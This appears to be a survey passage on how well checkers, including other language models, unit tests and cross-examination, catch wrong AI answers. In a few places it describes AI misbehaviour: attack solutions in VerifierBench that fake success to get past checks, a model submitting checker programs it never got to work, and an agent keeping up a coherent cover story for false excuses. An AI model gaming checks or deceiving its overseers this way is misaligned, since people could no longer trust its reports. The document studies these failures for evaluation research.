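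This happens because the exercises that reach later attempts are mostly hard ones, even though each attempt is an independent draw and the tenth is no worse than the first. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that uses numbers from Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of exercises are easy, and each attempt at one has an 87% chance of being correct. For the rest, the chance is 13%. The tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The chance that an exercise is easy is 58% before any attempt and 17% after one rejection.

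| Attempt | Adds correct solutions (points) | Adds wrong solutions that pass (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If a wrong solution does no more harm than no solution, more attempts never hurt, although they soon stop helping. The low numbers of attempts therefore depend on the harm assigned to a wrong solution, and Stroebl and colleagues don't claim to know the right value for any real application.

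They couldn't explain one exception. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong solutions rose much more slowly with each attempt, and the best number of attempts was much higher when wrong answers carried a small penalty. The experiments also cover only short coding exercises with tests written by people, whereas a language model acting as the checker would reject some right answers too. The ceiling doesn't depend on these details, because it follows from the precision formula whenever f is above zero.

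### What later work confirms and changes

Iyengar gives an exact formula for how quickly a system reaches the ceiling. On a single problem, the chance of returning a right answer within N attempts is

precision × (1 − (1 − acceptance rate)^N)

On the hard problem above, where the precision is 25% and the acceptance rate 36%, five attempts already give a 22% success rate, and further attempts can add at most three percentage points. With few attempts, the result is close to what a checker with no false acceptances would give, but the gap grows with each further attempt.

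In later work, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false positives, meaning that more of their accepted solutions are wrong. Iyengar reports replicating their results and finds that the false positive rate f, the share of wrong solutions that pass, is higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval+. Both findings can be true because they use different denominators. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make tend to be subtle enough to get past the tests.

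Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With those values of f and tests that never reject a correct solution, about 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The strong model does better despite its much higher f because it produces far fewer wrong solutions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the same point with calculus, showing that when f is fixed and t = 1, the wrong share of accepted answers always rises as the generator's accuracy falls. It also warns that heavy sampling lets more wrong answers into training data.

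Because f depends on both the generator and the checker, someone who swaps in a better generator has to measure it again. If the checker gives a score, adjusting the passing mark for each generator can correct for the difference, but unit tests have no such mark to adjust. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on the wrong answers of a large and a small Llama model. With a fixed passing mark, 16 of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When the mark was adjusted so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would give.

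*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies many problems that share one budget of attempts. If a problem has a chance p of being solved on each try, attempt k + 1 adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving it. After nine attempts, a tenth adds most where p is about 10%, and almost nothing where p is 0.1%. A common rule nevertheless gives the hardest problems the most attempts. In replays of stored attempts at maths, code and formal proofs, the best published rule of this kind achieved at least half of the possible gain on sets the model mostly solved, but at most 13% on hard sets.

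Bae raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%, using a reliable checker and identifying solvable problems from a related model's past results. Similar gains remained when the checker rejected 20% of right answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. This is consistent with the formulas. If the generator is right 2% of the time, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.05) accepts nearly three wrong answers for every right one. So f has to be small compared with a. On hard problems, most accepted answers can be wrong at a false acceptance rate that would be fine on easy ones.

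### Mistakes that checkers share

Adding a second checker can lower a high false acceptance rate if an answer is released only when both accept it. If each checker accepts 30% of wrong answers and the checkers' mistakes are independent, both accept only 9% of wrong answers.

Models that learned from much the same text are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose that 20% of wrong answers are so plausible that every checker accepts them. For a single checker to have f = 30%, it must accept 12.5% of the remaining wrong answers, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. If errors on those remaining answers are independent, two checkers would both accept 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 21%, of all wrong answers, and a hundred checkers would still all accept 20%.

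Each extra checker also gets its own chance to reject a right answer. If those rejections are independent, t falls from 90% to 81% and then to 73%. For a generator with a = 0.7:

| Checkers that must all accept | t | f, independent | Precision, independent | f, 20% shared | Precision, 20% shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 30% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 95.5% | 21.3% | 89.9% |
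| 3 | 73% | 2.7% | 98.4% | 20.2% | 89.4% |

When the checkers share blind spots, the second one adds 2.4 points of precision and raises the cost of an accepted answer from 1.94 to 2.68, even if it reads only what the first one accepted. The third slightly lowers precision. Nearly all the wrong answers left by then are ones that every checker accepts, so the third removes mostly right answers.

Majority voting has a similar problem, since it reinforces the verdict most of the judges already favour. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the precision ceiling on a problem exactly when they raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. In the data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and nine votes did no better than one. Nine votes helped on GPQA because they cut the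 acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter.

### Paying for the checker from a fixed budget

The formulas so far add the cost of checking to the cost of generating. If the budget is fixed, every token the checker reads or writes is one the generator can't use. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, include this constraint in a model of long tasks. Language model agents carry out the task as a chain of steps, each agent hands a written summary to the next, and the task succeeds only if every step does.

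Let e be the chance that a step fails. The checker catches a share q of failures, which corresponds to 1 − f above. But with probability ρ, the generator and the checker share the cause of the failure, and then the checker misses it. The share it really catches is c = q(1 − ρ). Each catch triggers one retry, which fails with probability e′, so the step fails with probability

e(1 − c) + e · c · e′

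Consider a model that answers wrongly 30% of the time on both its first attempt and its retry, with a checker that catches 70% of the wrong answers. Checking and retrying lowers the failure rate from 30% to about 15% if errors on the two attempts are uncorrelated, but only to about 23% if their correlation is 0.5.

The summary, the step, the check and a possible retry must all fit into the step's token budget. So e is the generator's failure rate when it has only part of that budget, and the checked system should be compared with the same generator when it also gets the tokens set aside for the check and the retry. Suppose those extra tokens would reduce its failure rate to 20%. Then the checker is worth having if ρ is 0, but worse than having no checker if ρ is one half. Whether a checker is worth having therefore depends on how well the generator would do with the extra tokens, as well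 as on how well the checker catches mistakes.

Checking helps more with long chains than with single answers, because one bad step spoils the whole task. If each of 100 steps fails 1% of the time, the task succeeds 37% of the time. A checker that catches 70% of failures raises that to 74%, or to 52% if half the failures have a shared cause. Neither figure counts what the generator loses by giving up tokens. Both are also somewhat high, because Anchan and Sen assume the checker never rejects good work. If it sent back one good step in ten, and each redone step had its own 1% chance of failing, the 74% would drop to about 67%.

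The same model covers the choice between taking a majority vote over many answers and letting one agent think for longer. Each option has a floor, an error rate that more computation can't reduce. The vote can't correct failures that most samples share, and longer thinking leaves some errors however long it goes on. With enough computation, the option with the lower floor makes fewer errors. The correlation between pairs of samples isn't enough to determine the vote's floor. In an illustration by Anchan and Sen, a vote over samples that fail 5.5% of the time with a correlation of 0.12 has a floor somewhere between 0 and 3.1%.

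No one has yet tested the checking part of this model, but Anchan and Sen tested the rest by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model, keep the running balance of long ledgers. Agents that handed over every five transactions beat a single agent at all three lengths tried, and the mathematical model predicted their success rates to within 9 percentage points. Anchan and Sen suspect that ρ is lower for a checker that starts with a fresh context than for an agent reviewing its own work in the same conversation, which would make checks more worthwhile at handovers. They suggest testing this by using the same prompt to check the same outputs in both positions.

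## Experiments on how well models judge answers

The formulas for an imperfect checker need values for t and f, the shares of right and wrong answers that it accepts. To measure these shares, researchers give the checker answers they already know to be right or wrong and count how many of each it accepts. This works only for tasks with known answers, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics, multiple-choice questions, puzzles and code. There is much less evidence on how well models judge essays or business plans.

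Most of the wrong answers in these experiments also came from failed attempts to solve the problem, by generators that had not been trained to get answers past a checker. Such training might make errors much harder to catch, and false acceptance rates could then be higher than the ones below.

### Difficulty, generator strength and checker strength

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers and their own. One was GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and the others were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, attempting each one 64 times. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. Each model then judged eight answers per problem from every model, including itself, with half of the eight correct where possible.

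On hard problems, checkers accepted a smaller share of right answers (t), while the share of wrong answers they caught followed no consistent trend. This seems to be because a checker often solves the problem itself and compares the results. Its own solution is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, which leads it to reject right answers that disagree. A language model that searched the checkers' explanations found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, so more than half remain unexplained.

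The generator's strength mainly affected f. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures are for the same problems, which every generator had got wrong at least once. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. This pattern fits Iyengar's finding that wrong programs from stronger models pass unit tests more often.

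A checker that accepts 83% of wrong answers (f = 83%) is almost useless. Even if it accepted every right answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 1.2.

The checker's strength mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where its balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its success at solving problems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% however strong the checker was, and on hard reasoning questions it fell below 50%. On easy problems, strong checkers with similar problem-solving ability could differ a lot in balanced accuracy.

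This explains why the small Qwen2.5-7B could replace GPT-4o as a checker with little loss in experiments by Zhou and colleagues when problems were very easy or very hard, or when the generator was strong. But in those cases neither checker raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points.

A good checker can bring a weak generator close to a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered the answers of both. That is one of the better cases, as checking mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator across all the problems in a subject.

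Zhou and colleagues used the same 181 problems to ask whether a strong model is better employed as a checker or as a generator:

| Set-up | Accuracy | GPT-4o tokens per prompt | Qwen3-4B tokens per prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | – | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, checked by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

GPT-4o used 193 tokens as a checker, 40% as many as it used as a generator, for practically the same accuracy. Someone who runs the small model, Qwen3-4B, on their own hardware and pays OpenAI by the token would save money. But the two models together used 744 tokens, more than GPT-4o alone. The 193 tokens also can't include the solutions GPT-4o had to read, which averaged 551 tokens. Qwen3-4B was already right 93.8% of the time without a checker, so the comparison is over a gain of about 1.6 points.

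### The measured gap between checking and producing

None of these figures directly measures whether a model checks answers better than it produces them. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, made that comparison on mathematics near the limit of what models could do at the time. They took 80 recent olympiad problems, most requiring proofs, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in steps. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification, and marked 58% of the steps correct.

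Each of the three models then judged the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues cautiously conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it.

Their comparison sets a low bar. A checker that calls every step correct agrees with the mathematicians only on the steps that the generator got right, so its score equals the generator's. A checker scores higher than the generator if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. On a problem where fewer than half of the steps are right, flipping a coin would beat the generator on average. The result shows that the models' objections to their own proofs were right more often than not, which is useful but much weaker than showing that they are good at checking.

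Among the 29 checkers tested, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps and 89.7% on whole solutions, but only 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step. Several large open models, including Qwen2.5-72B (56.0%) and Llama-3.3-70B (54.3%), were barely better than guessing on single steps because they approved nearly everything. In one case, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro generalized an equation it had proved for only a single input.

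Longer reasoning improved gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest, on a stricter measure that penalizes checkers for being good at only one half of the job. Sampling up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B and taking a majority vote on each step made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a proof has to be followed step by step, so several quick readings can't replace a careful one.

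Complexity theory gives no reason to expect models to be better at checking facts than at stating them, but Davidson and colleagues found such a gap and traced it to training. They taught eight small open models 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, each phrased in ten ways. After every pass through the data, they asked each model to state each fact and, separately, to say whether a given version of it was true. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. Most eventually learned to do both, and the gap closed. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

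The researchers couldn't control what commercial models had learned, so they used facts that the web covers to different degrees: share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could neither state nor recognise the most obscure facts, and could do both with the best-known ones. They were better at recognising the facts in between than at stating them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

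If GPT-5.4 judged its own answers that well, filtering them would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the incorrect scores in this test came from the researchers, and the model is likely to find its own incorrect scores more plausible. Giving the models more time to reason did not meaningfully improve either ability.

A checker that relies on memory may accept outdated answers. Davidson and colleagues retrained their small models with a new answer to each invented question. The models then gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. The commercial models showed a milder version of this with the weekly Billboard song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

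### Checking across model families

If a model often misses its own mistakes, the obvious remedy is to have a different model check its answers. Lu and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, with 37 models on nine benchmarks. Their main comparisons use the 21 models that were trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The other 16 are base models without that training, 12 from Qwen and four from Llama.

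The experiment sorts the models into seven families, counting base and trained versions as separate families. Some "cross-family" pairs are related, because all four models in the DeepSeek family are Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. All the models therefore derive from the base models of two companies, Meta and Alibaba. Counting related pairs as cross-family probably makes the measured advantage of cross-family checking smaller than it would be with unrelated models.

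Verifier gain (the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers the checker accepts) was largest when the checker and solver came from different model families, smaller when they were different models from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate checkers overall, but they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. In Lu and colleagues' resampling runs, which covered all 144 pairings of 12 of the smaller models, pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more.

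They attribute the weak results of self-checking to reasoning models already checking their work as they go. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model has already missed any mistake that survives this process, so asking it to look again adds little. But a phrase search can't distinguish a real check from a verbal habit, and the four model families differ in many other ways.

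The comparison between base and reasoning-trained Qwen models gives the explanation some support. Reasoning training made the models much better at solving problems, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. It reduced the gain from self-checking and increased the gain from checking answers from other model families.

Part of the disadvantage of self-checking may come from how hard the answers are to check. Zhou and colleagues found that a strong generator's mistakes are hard for any checker to catch. A strong model faces such mistakes when it checks itself, but its average on other families includes many weaker generators. Self-checking would therefore look worse for strong models even if they had no blind spot for their own work. A fairer test would compare different checkers on the same generator's answers.

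In one analysis, Lu and colleagues measured how predictable each generator's text was to each checker, then subtracted that generator's average over all checkers. This removes differences between generators, so differences in their strength can't explain the result. Checkers still accepted more wrong answers when they found the text more predictable than other checkers did, and the gain from checking still fell in cross-family pairs. The analysis doesn't remove differences between checkers, and a checker that finds most text predictable might also be lenient for some other reason. Still, this is the best evidence in the study that models favour answers resembling their own. A simpler measure, how similar two models' solutions are in wording and content, gave the same result.

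The kind of task mattered too. Checking raised accuracy most on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, a puzzle in which one must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Lu and colleagues point out that Sudoku and 3SAT are the kind of problem for which complexity theory predicts a gap. But their formulas had at most eight variables, which leaves 256 combinations to try, and their Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells. At that size, worst-case running times hardly matter. A more likely reason is that a checker can test one row or one clause at a time. (They also write that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut. There is one, which is to multiply both sides by a random vector, but it saves little on the 4-by-4 matrices they used.)

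Checking helped least on knowledge questions, which seems to contradict Davidson and colleagues, but the question format may explain the difference. Davidson and colleagues asked for the fact itself, while the knowledge benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where the generator only has to recognise the right answer. Checking an answer then requires the same ability, so it is hardly any easier than choosing one.

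### Mistakes that models share

A checker from another family helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, where each was right more than 90% of the time. Both failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Suppose each model fails on 10% of questions. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. If they fail together twice as often, both fail on 2%, and the second model is still right on 80% of the questions the first gets wrong, rather than 90%. This much overlap makes a cross-check less effective but still useful. The overlap could come from similar training data or from some dates being more obscure than others, but it weakens the check equally in either case.

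*Hard2Verify* shows how easily one can mistake hard-to-spot errors for a model's preference for its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own proofs than in other models' proofs, which Pandit and colleagues connect with earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's mistakes seem to have been hard for any checker to spot. Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest to catch for all three models, including Claude itself.

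Gemini's treatment of correct steps is better evidence of a preference. It accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs, but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate varied less depending on which model wrote the proof. These results cover only three models and one type of task, so they can't establish how common such preferences are, but they suggest that the preferences differ between models of similar strength.

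### How much of the work the checker sees

When a model works as an agent, a checker can review its actions one at a time or several at once. Reviewing eight planned actions in one call costs less than making eight separate calls, and it lets the checker see more of the plan. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tests whether it also makes the checker's verdicts better.

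The experiment started with correct action plans for two simulated settings, an online shop's customer service and AppWorld, a collection of everyday apps. Each test case had two versions that differed only in the last action. It was correct in one version, and in the other it was a mistake that the software would have carried out, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer hadn't asked for. The checker saw that action alone or at the end of a batch of two, three, five or eight. Because the error stayed the same, only the size of the batch could change the verdict.

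In the shop, Llama-3.3-70B caught 77% of the errors when it reviewed single actions and 97% when it reviewed batches of eight. But it also rejected more correct work, going from 42% of the correct single actions to 94% of the correct batches. Han and colleagues therefore score a checker by the share of errors it catches minus the share of correct work it rejects. This score, t − f, is zero for a checker that rejects everything.

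| Actions per review (shop) | Llama-3.3-70B: correct work rejected | t − f (points) | Claude Opus 4.8: correct work rejected | t − f (points) | GPT-5.6 Sol: correct work rejected | t − f (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 42% | 35 | 3% | 95 | 10% | 86 |
| 2 | 19% | 60 | 19% | 81 | 29% | 71 |
| 3 | 55% | 35 | 32% | 68 | 55% | 44 |
| 5 | 81% | 11 | 74% | 26 | 90% | 9 |
| 8 | 94% | 4 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

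All six checkers did best with one or two actions in both settings. Scores fell less sharply in AppWorld, where Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 66 points with single actions to 29 with eight.

The larger batches contained less text in this design, because the checker didn't see the results of actions the agent had yet to carry out, so the length of the text wasn't the problem. For example, an agent might plan to look up an order and then exchange an item from it. A checker that reviews both actions together has to judge the exchange without knowing what is in the order, whereas one that reviews them one at a time already has the result of the lookup. The checkers were told that a missing result was no reason to reject an action, but they increasingly rejected actions for that reason.

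Han and colleagues confirmed this by adding the missing results. In the shop, Llama-3.3-70B then rejected 29% of the correct batches of eight, down from 94%, and its score rose from 4 points to 49. In AppWorld, adding the results removed only 38% of the increase in false rejections, and the rest remains unexplained. A real system can't supply results in advance, and having a model predict them recovered almost none of the lost performance for batches of eight.

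The percentages for the shop are uncertain because there were only 31 correct cases, so each one counts for about three percentage points. The false rejection rates may also be higher than they would be in everyday use. Llama-3.3-70B rejected correct actions about a third as often when they came from a model's own draft instead of the reference plan, though that rate still rose with batch size.

### Checkers that models write as programs

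A model can write a program to judge answers instead of judging each one itself. The program costs little to run and gives reasons that a person can inspect. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and software environment for 222 agent tasks, and asked for a program that would accept any valid solution and reject the rest. The tasks involved calling software tools, changing records in simulated businesses and apps, and fixing code. The researchers then ran each program on hidden solutions, 4,993 in all, including several valid ones for most tasks.

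Unlike most of the checkers described so far, every model's programs rejected wrong solutions more reliably than they accepted right ones. GPT-6 Astra did best, with programs that rejected 95% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 67% of the right ones. Across the 19 models, the programs accepted between 21% and 70% of right solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of wrong ones.

A few hundred of the wrong solutions were deliberate attacks, which faked signs of success or exploited gaps in a check. GPT-6 Astra's programs accepted 7.4% of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accepted 0.8%. These rates are low partly because the programs were strict with all solutions. For example, on the tasks that involved changing records, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the attacks but only 23% of the valid solutions. Yin and colleagues wrote the attacks in advance, so the test doesn't cover a generator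 that learns to exploit a particular program.

In the records that Yin and colleagues examined, programs that rejected every solution to a task accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. One task concerned a bank customer who wanted to close a credit card. GPT-6 Astra's program had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query for looking up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid test solutions used that query, so the program rejected them all. Another program had to count the office items in a shop order and used a list of keywords that didn't include headphones.

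Tasks with many acceptable answers are hard for any checker, but especially for a program, because its programmer has to foresee all of those answers. A language model can read a solution and decide that an unexpected step is harmless. People also make mistakes when they write checking programs. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the existing benchmarks, and 35 of the 45 came from a benchmark whose software counted skipped tests as passed.

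The software around the model made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8's score (again t − f, in points) rose from 54 to 66 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the best result in the study. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 53 to 26 in OpenAI's Codex. These tools come with different prompts and reasoning settings, so it isn't clear from the experiment which difference was responsible. Asking GPT-6 Astra for more reasoning changed its overall score by about a point at most, but made it use up its allowance of 20 test runs far more often, sometimes before it had written the program.

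The models could test their programs on their own solutions, but this often failed to reveal the problem. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs by GPT-6 Astra. In eight cases, the model never got its program to accept a solution but submitted it anyway. In the other eight, the program passed the model's tests because they were based on the same wrong assumption as the program. For example, one program rejected any change to certain files in Django, a framework for building websites, although the task allowed such changes. The model had tested the program with a fix to a different file, which it accepted.

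## Experiments on cross-examination and written critique

The checkers in the last set of experiments mostly read an answer and returned a verdict. Other checkers cross-examine the generator to find contradictions, or write a critique of the answer.

### Cross-examination step by step

Cohen and colleagues designed cross-examination for short factual claims. The method consists entirely of prompts and needs no training:

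1. The examiner receives the claim and writes a first set of questions. The generator answers them one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the replies and decides whether to ask follow-up questions. If it does, the generator answers those too. This continues for at most five rounds.
3. The examiner concludes that the claim is correct or incorrect.

Suppose a generator claims that Gustav Holst finished *The Planets* in 1920. The examiner asks when an orchestra first played the suite, and the generator answers September 1918. The examiner asks whether the orchestra played all seven movements at that performance, and the generator answers yes. An orchestra can't play a whole suite two years before the composer finishes it, so at least one of the three statements is false. The examiner can reject the claim without knowing that the right year is 1917.

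### What the first experiment found

Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. LAMA and PopQA turn simple facts into questions or gaps to fill, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions collects questions from real users. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-3 each examined its own claims, and ChatGPT also examined those of LLaMA-7B, a small open model.

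The table gives the results for ChatGPT examining itself three times and taking the majority verdict. The paper reports the first three columns, and the last two follow from them.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT's accuracy | Wrong claims rejected (recall) | Rejected claims that were wrong (the paper's "precision") | Right claims rejected | Accepted claims that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LAMA | 80.9% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 3% | 94% |
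| TriviaQA | 77.2% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 4% | 94% |
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 14% | 80% |
| PopQA | 45.6% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 15% | 82% |

These are large gains for a model checking itself. When asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT withdrew only 18% to 36% of its wrong claims. Telling it to answer "I don't know" when unsure caught 52% to 67% of them, but also removed many more right answers.

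For GPT-3, the researchers could also see the probability the model assigned to its answer, so they tested rejecting claims below a cut-off. This caught about as many wrong claims as cross-examination, or more. But on LAMA it also rejected about 35% of correct claims, compared with 5% for a majority vote over three cross-examinations. Cross-examination also did better than showing the model worked examples of when to answer "don't know".

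The simpler methods need at most one extra call to a model, while cross-examination needs many. When ChatGPT cross-examined itself, it generated an average of seven questions per claim, over an opening round and about two rounds of follow-ups. If each answer takes one call and each follow-up round takes two more (one to decide whether to continue and one to write the questions), one examination takes about 14 calls and three take about 40.

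It is less clear that the follow-up questions are worth asking. Removing them lowered GPT-3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.2 to 3.9 points compared with a single examination. Cohen and colleagues stress their importance because the score was 6 to 10 points lower without them, but that comparison is with the majority vote of three examinations. The three differ only because the examiner samples its follow-up questions at random, so voting can't help without follow-ups. Most of the 6 to 10 point difference seems to come from examining the claim three times.

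### How a false claim survives questioning

If the generator also dates the first performance of *The Planets* to 1920, its answers agree and the false claim passes. In one real case, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked again, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. This answer describes a cube, since an octahedron has six vertices, but it is consistent with the claim. Cross-examination is not guaranteed to expose a false claim with high probability, as random questions do in an interactive proof.

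Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations to see what went wrong. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the generator had answered at least one question incorrectly. They suggest that the model had learned a set of false facts that support one another.

The researchers also asked the models to make up false answers and then cross-examined them on those answers. By majority verdict, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its made-up answers, compared with 76% to 84% of its genuine mistakes. One made-up claim put Fontenay in Antarctica, which contradicts nearly everything a model has learned about the place, whereas a genuine mistake may be consistent with the model's other mistakes. Tests with planted falsehoods can therefore overstate how well cross-examination detects genuine mistakes.

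Cross-examination can also reject correct claims. For example, the generator might correctly give 1917 as the year *The Planets* was completed and 1920 as the year of its first complete public performance. If the examiner treats 1920 as the year of completion, it will reject the 1917 claim as contradictory. The generator can also cause a false rejection by answering a follow-up question incorrectly, which happened in about 45% of the false rejections in the sample.

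*Cross-Examiner (2025)* describes a design that should make misreadings less likely. Its examiner writes yes-or-no questions along with the answers that would agree with the generator's explanation, and a separate step compares those answers with the actual replies. Because the expected answers are set in advance, the examiner has less room to reinterpret a reply, though it can still get an expected answer wrong.

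A claim also counts as rejected when the examiner gives no clear verdict, which happened for 9% to 15% of claims. With GPT-3, these cases make up roughly a quarter of all rejections in single examinations, so a system that treated a missing verdict differently could get quite different results.

### Mistakes that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

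They then tested methods of detecting errors. Each score is the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method that looks for disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, since self-consistent errors leave no disagreement to find. But asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent ones. Cross-examination wasn't tested, but it might do better because it asks related questions as well as repeating the original one.

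Another model can help because it rarely repeats the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer and trained a small classifier on that model's internal states. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in science questions, adding Llama-3.1-70B as the second model raised the score from 0.83 to 0.88. Even a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.85.

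*Verify when Uncertain (2025)* similarly finds that existing methods already extract nearly all the information available from comparing a model's answers with one another, and that comparing them with a second model's answers adds more. A different model used as the examiner should therefore help most if it also answers the question itself. If it only looks for contradictions in the generator's replies, it can still miss a falsehood that the generator repeats consistently.

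Another remedy is to use outside evidence. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared signals from the generator, such as uncertainty and disagreement between samples, with checks against documents retrieved from sources like Wikipedia. Neither approach was better in all cases. They caught different errors, and combining them worked best. *PICon* (2026), a framework for questioning models that play invented people, also uses outside evidence. When a model claims to have a degree, the questioner asks for the university, the thesis title and the supervisor's name, because these can turn out not to exist even if the story is consistent.

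### Questioning newer models

A long conversation doesn't necessarily expose more contradictions. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions (2026)* reports that an examiner asking about an image over several turns drew out more false statements than fixed tests did. But when the models could see the earlier turns, they tended to repeat and elaborate on what they had already claimed. That examiner was trying to provoke new errors, whereas a cross-examiner has to judge a claim the model has already made. A cross-examiner may therefore do better to ask some questions in a fresh conversation, where the model can't see its earlier claim.

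*HalluHard (2026)* counted how often models repeated incorrect references from their first answer later in the conversation. GPT-5.2 repeated 20% of them, compared with 5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Another model wrote the follow-up questions, which were ordinary ones meant to keep the conversation going. The low figures don't show that the models corrected themselves, because the models may have cited something else.

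In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), a model played a user who pressed an agent on its false technical excuses. The user claimed to have contrary evidence, such as a bank status page that showed no problems. In one setting, the agent responded with a single coherent cover story instead of increasingly strange claims. An examiner that only looks for contradictions would have trouble catching such an agent.

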